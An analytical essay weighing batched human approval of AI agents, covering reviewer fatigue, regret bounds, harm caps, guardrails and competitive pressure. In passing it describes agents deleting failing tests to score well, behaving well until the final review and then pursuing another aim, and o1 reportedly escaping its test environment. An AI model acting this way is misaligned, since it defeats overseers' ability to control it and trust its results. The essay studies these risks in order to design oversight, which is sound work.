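Gwern also argues that acting makes a system better at learning. A system learns more from the same effort if it can choose which part of an input to examine, how long to compute, which examples to train on and which experiment to run next. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, but it reached superhuman strength only by playing against itself. A collection of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grasps, so a system that only analysed the collection would learn almost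 nothing, whereas an agent can try its best movement, see how it fails and improve it.

These examples involve adaptation, but nearly all of it happens inside a computer or could happen in a simulation, where a wrong choice harms nobody. A developer could let the agent run unlimited experiments on a copy of the payments program and require approval only for changes to the live one. Batched approval could therefore keep much of the benefit of adaptation that Karnofsky's tool would lose by taking its data as fixed. The approval requirement matters when the agent needs information that only the live system can supply, such as how real customers react to a new error message.

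Gwern also offers a proof that agents are never worse than tools. An agent can choose to only communicate, so with enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, it can always match a tool. By the same reasoning, an agent with unlimited rounds can match one with four. The proof does not show how large the advantage is, though, and one of Gwern's examples suggests that a little freedom can bring almost as much benefit as a lot. Joining the shorter of two randomly chosen queues, instead of a single random queue, greatly reduces the longest expected wait, while choosing among three or more adds comparatively little.

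### One limit for every task

The second premise holds for only some tasks. Four rounds are nearly enough to choose among stable repair strategies, but in a chained task, one round too few can multiply the work thousands of times. Any single limit that a company or regulator applies to all tasks will therefore be looser than necessary for some and far too strict for others.

The developer could set the limit task by task, or approve a read-only policy that lets the agent follow a chain of records to its end. Both require the developer to know the kind of task, which may not become clear until the agent is partway through. An agent that can ask for extra rounds avoids this problem but requires more approvals.

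A high retained share can also hide a difference that matters commercially. In the example used to introduce the measure, the agent with four approved plans kept 92% of the benefit but left six times as many faults unrepaired, which a shop choosing between two payment companies would notice.

### Whether a person can judge a batch

The third premise has the least support, because reviewers in experiments missed many of the faults researchers had planted. Gwern gives reasons to expect reviewers to get worse, since people check a system's answers less as they come to trust it, and they lose the skills needed to find its mistakes. Gwern also cites Stuart Armstrong's point that a tool's summary of a plan may leave out a drawback that matters to people, or make the plan look as attractive as possible.

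In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, players increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes one as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. A developer who edits an expert agent's plans could likewise make them worse.

In chess, however, the player and the program share a single goal, which is to win. A developer has other reasons to reject a plan, such as a legal duty or a promise to a customer that the agent has no information about. The comparison with chess therefore applies to judgments about whether a plan will work, but much less to judgments about whether it is permissible.

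Another system could help the reviewer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world instead of acting in it. It would combine a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Both would include uncertainty estimates in their output. One proposed use is as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the probability is too high.

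A developer could ask such a system how likely a repair plan is to destroy order data. If the design works, the answer would not be slanted towards approval, which would address Armstrong's concern. A guardrail would have to limit the risk of a whole batch of actions, because 1,000 independent actions that each have a 0.1% chance of causing harm have a 63% chance of causing harm at least once. Scientist AI is still a research proposal. A guardrail that approves an agent's actions on its own also removes the person from the decision.

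Anthropic draws a different lesson from its records of how people supervise agents. It argues that rules requiring people to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits" (quoted in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*). It would instead ask whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in lighter rules, but the experiments on approval fatigue support its criticism.

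A rule requiring four approved plans would avoid most of the friction, but it would still prescribe a fixed way of working. The second half of the objection therefore applies until someone shows that people catch more faults in plans than in single actions. However, monitoring comes too late for an action that nobody can undo.

### Why the number of rounds does not limit harm

The fourth premise conflates how often an agent changes its policy with how much damage each policy can do. An agent can apply an approved policy any number of times. If a developer approves the rule "refund every customer whose order crashed after payment" and the rule misidentifies crashed orders, the agent can send 50,000 wrong refunds without ever changing its policy.

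Suppose the agent runs for a million steps in M equal batches. Each batch uses a new policy, and there is a 10% chance that the policy is harmful at every step. The reviewer catches half of the harmful policies, and the agent replaces them with safe ones. Each batch then has a 5% chance of running a harmful policy.

| Rounds, M | Steps under each approval | Harmful steps expected | Chance of at least one harmful batch | Chance that at least half of all steps are harmful |
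|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 200,000 | 50,000 | 23% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 92% | Negligible |

The reviewer halves the expected harm, from 100,000 steps to 50,000, but the number of rounds has no effect on it. Fewer rounds make harm rarer but larger when it occurs. More rounds would reduce the expected harm if harmful results led the reviewer to fix the policy at the next review, and would increase it if the extra requests made the reviewer careless.

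Methods designed for few rounds also commit to many steps at a time. The five-batch schedule for stable options ends with a batch of 360,000 steps, and the two-batch schedule ends with one of 990,000. These long batches keep regret low, but they are dangerous if an option causes harm that the reward does not measure. In reinforcement learning, a single batch may also contain thousands of different policies.

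A low regret bound does not rule out a disaster, for three reasons. First, many bounds limit only the average regret over possible runs. An algorithm that loses 1,000 units of reward in every run has the same expected regret as one that loses nothing in 999 of 1,000 runs and a million units in the other.

Another reason is that the theorems apply only when a single step can lose at most one unit. Suppose a failed repair costs $10 and destroying the order database costs $10 million. For the theorems to cover both, one unit has to be worth at least $10 million. A regret of 1,250 units, the rate for five batches, would then allow losses of $12.5 billion.

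Finally, regret measures only the stated reward, and the theorems assume that the algorithm pursues that reward. If the reward is the number of tests passed, an agent that deletes the failing tests can have no regret. An agent with a different aim could behave well until the last review and then pursue that aim in the final batch, which is also the longest.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that risks to people grow as users hand over more control. Their scale starts with a model that has no influence on what a program does next and ends with one that can write and run new code, which they call fully autonomous. By this definition, the robot controller that wrote ten short functions per episode was fully autonomous, even though it changed its policy only about ten times. An agent that replans after every step but can use only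 a fixed set of tools ranks lower. The scale mainly measures what a system can do, which is more directly related to harm than the number of rounds is.

A developer can directly limit how much money an agent can lose. If each approval covers at most 200 refunds of at most $50, four approvals can lose no more than $40,000 in refunds, however often the agent changes its plan between approvals. Software outside the agent's reach has to enforce the cap, because an agent may get around restrictions it can reach. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes a case in which OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

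In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler extends the idea of bounded tasks to AI as a whole. He expects advanced AI to take the form of many services, including some that develop other services, each performing a particular task with limited time and resources. No single agent with long-term goals has to run them. Batched approval suits this arrangement because each batch can be a bounded task.

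Limiting each service does not automatically limit what the services do together, though. One service could propose a change to the payments program, another could test it and a third could install it, forming a loop with no person in it. Drexler does not claim that such agents will never exist. According to a passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, the services model assumes that concerns about agents are important.

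### Competing with agents that never wait

Gwern's economic argument applies to batched approval through Amdahl's law, which states that speeding up one part of a process helps less as the other parts take up more of the total time. If a person accounts for half of the time a trading system takes to decide, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double its speed. The table shows the effect of a faster agent on the 2,000-step repair considered earlier, with half an hour for each reply.

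| Time per step | No approvals | 4 approvals | 13 approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 5.6 hours | 7.6 hours (1.4 times as long) | 12.1 hours (2.2 times) |
| 1 second | 33 minutes | 2.6 hours (4.6 times) | 7.1 hours (13 times) |
| 0.1 seconds | 3 minutes | 2.1 hours (37 times) | 6.6 hours (118 times) |

Four human approvals that barely matter today would become a severe handicap if agents worked a hundred times faster, at least in a race to finish a single task. Few high-frequency trading firms could accept that handicap. Gwern notes that leaving people out also makes it hard to stop a trading program before its losses mount.

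Waiting matters less when there are many tasks, because the agent can work on others in the meantime. The reviewer's attention then limits output. If each review takes nine minutes, a developer who spends six hours a day reviewing can supervise about three repairs a day when each needs 13 approvals, or ten when each needs four, however fast the agent is. Requiring fewer approvals therefore raises output if the reviewer can judge a larger batch in the same time.

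Drexler argues that human oversight need not slow the development of AI technology much, because people can oversee what companies use the technology for without taking part in every step of basic research. Gwern lists Drexler's book as an opposing view, in which narrow tools win economically despite the advantages of agency. So far companies have mostly chosen agents. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, this is because agents make business sense and users want them. A system administrator commenting on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* described the same pressure on a small scale. Once a program reliably answers a question, the administrator lets it act with as little human input as possible.

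Current models can do long tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, but they did worse when success depended on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for researchers at METR, the organisation that ran the study, and that the researchers found none of the evaluations useful.

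The 27-hour figure measures how difficult a task a model can complete. A 27-hour task might need three changes of plan or 3,000, so the figure does not show how much value would be lost by requiring approvals.

Approvals could even improve results on tasks this long. Suppose errors are equally likely at every point in a task. A 50% success rate at 27 hours then implies about 90% at four hours. If a reviewer checked the work every four hours and caught every error, the agent could redo the faulty stretches and finish every task with about 11% more work, instead of failing half of them. Real reviewers are far less reliable, and on checkable tasks an automatic test could do the same job.

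Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google is still one of the leading companies with this much human involvement, although its main rivals may involve people just as much.

The 88% doesn't measure the value lost to approvals either. Steering an agent or contributing code is different from approving a plan, and the figure counts a one-word correction the same as a day of rewriting. It doesn't show how fast the work would have gone without people, or how many faults they prevented. People may also have approved the other 12% of changes. Blake (2026), in *AI Coding Writes 75% of Google Code but Fails Security*, cites Google's statement in April that AI had generated 75% of its new production code and engineers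 had approved it.

Evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research is mixed. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in late November the chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

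If the estimate is right, a project loses more progress than it used to for each hour it waits for approval, and the temptation to remove approvals grows. But the estimate combines gains from unsupervised changes of course with gains from work that people directed. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that capability benchmarks may not reflect automation in practice, and propose measuring both how far AI has automated research and whether oversight keeps pace.

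Companies can also limit AI autonomy for reasons other than competition. Anthropic concluded in early 2026 that people give models less freedom than the models can handle, which suggests that users were then willing to give up some speed. That gap between freedom and ability may close as trust grows.

A rule that applied to every competitor would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of limiting autonomy. Karnofsky thought that anyone willing to release a dangerous agent to win a race would ignore advice about safe design, so they would have to be stopped by security measures. Feng and colleagues suggest a milder measure, an "autonomy certificate" in which an independent body describes how an agent behaves. A bank could then refuse to connect to a payments agent that wasn't certified for the level of autonomy the bank accepts. To limit harm, the certificate would have to state which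 actions the agent can take, how many it can take under one approval, and how often it must stop.
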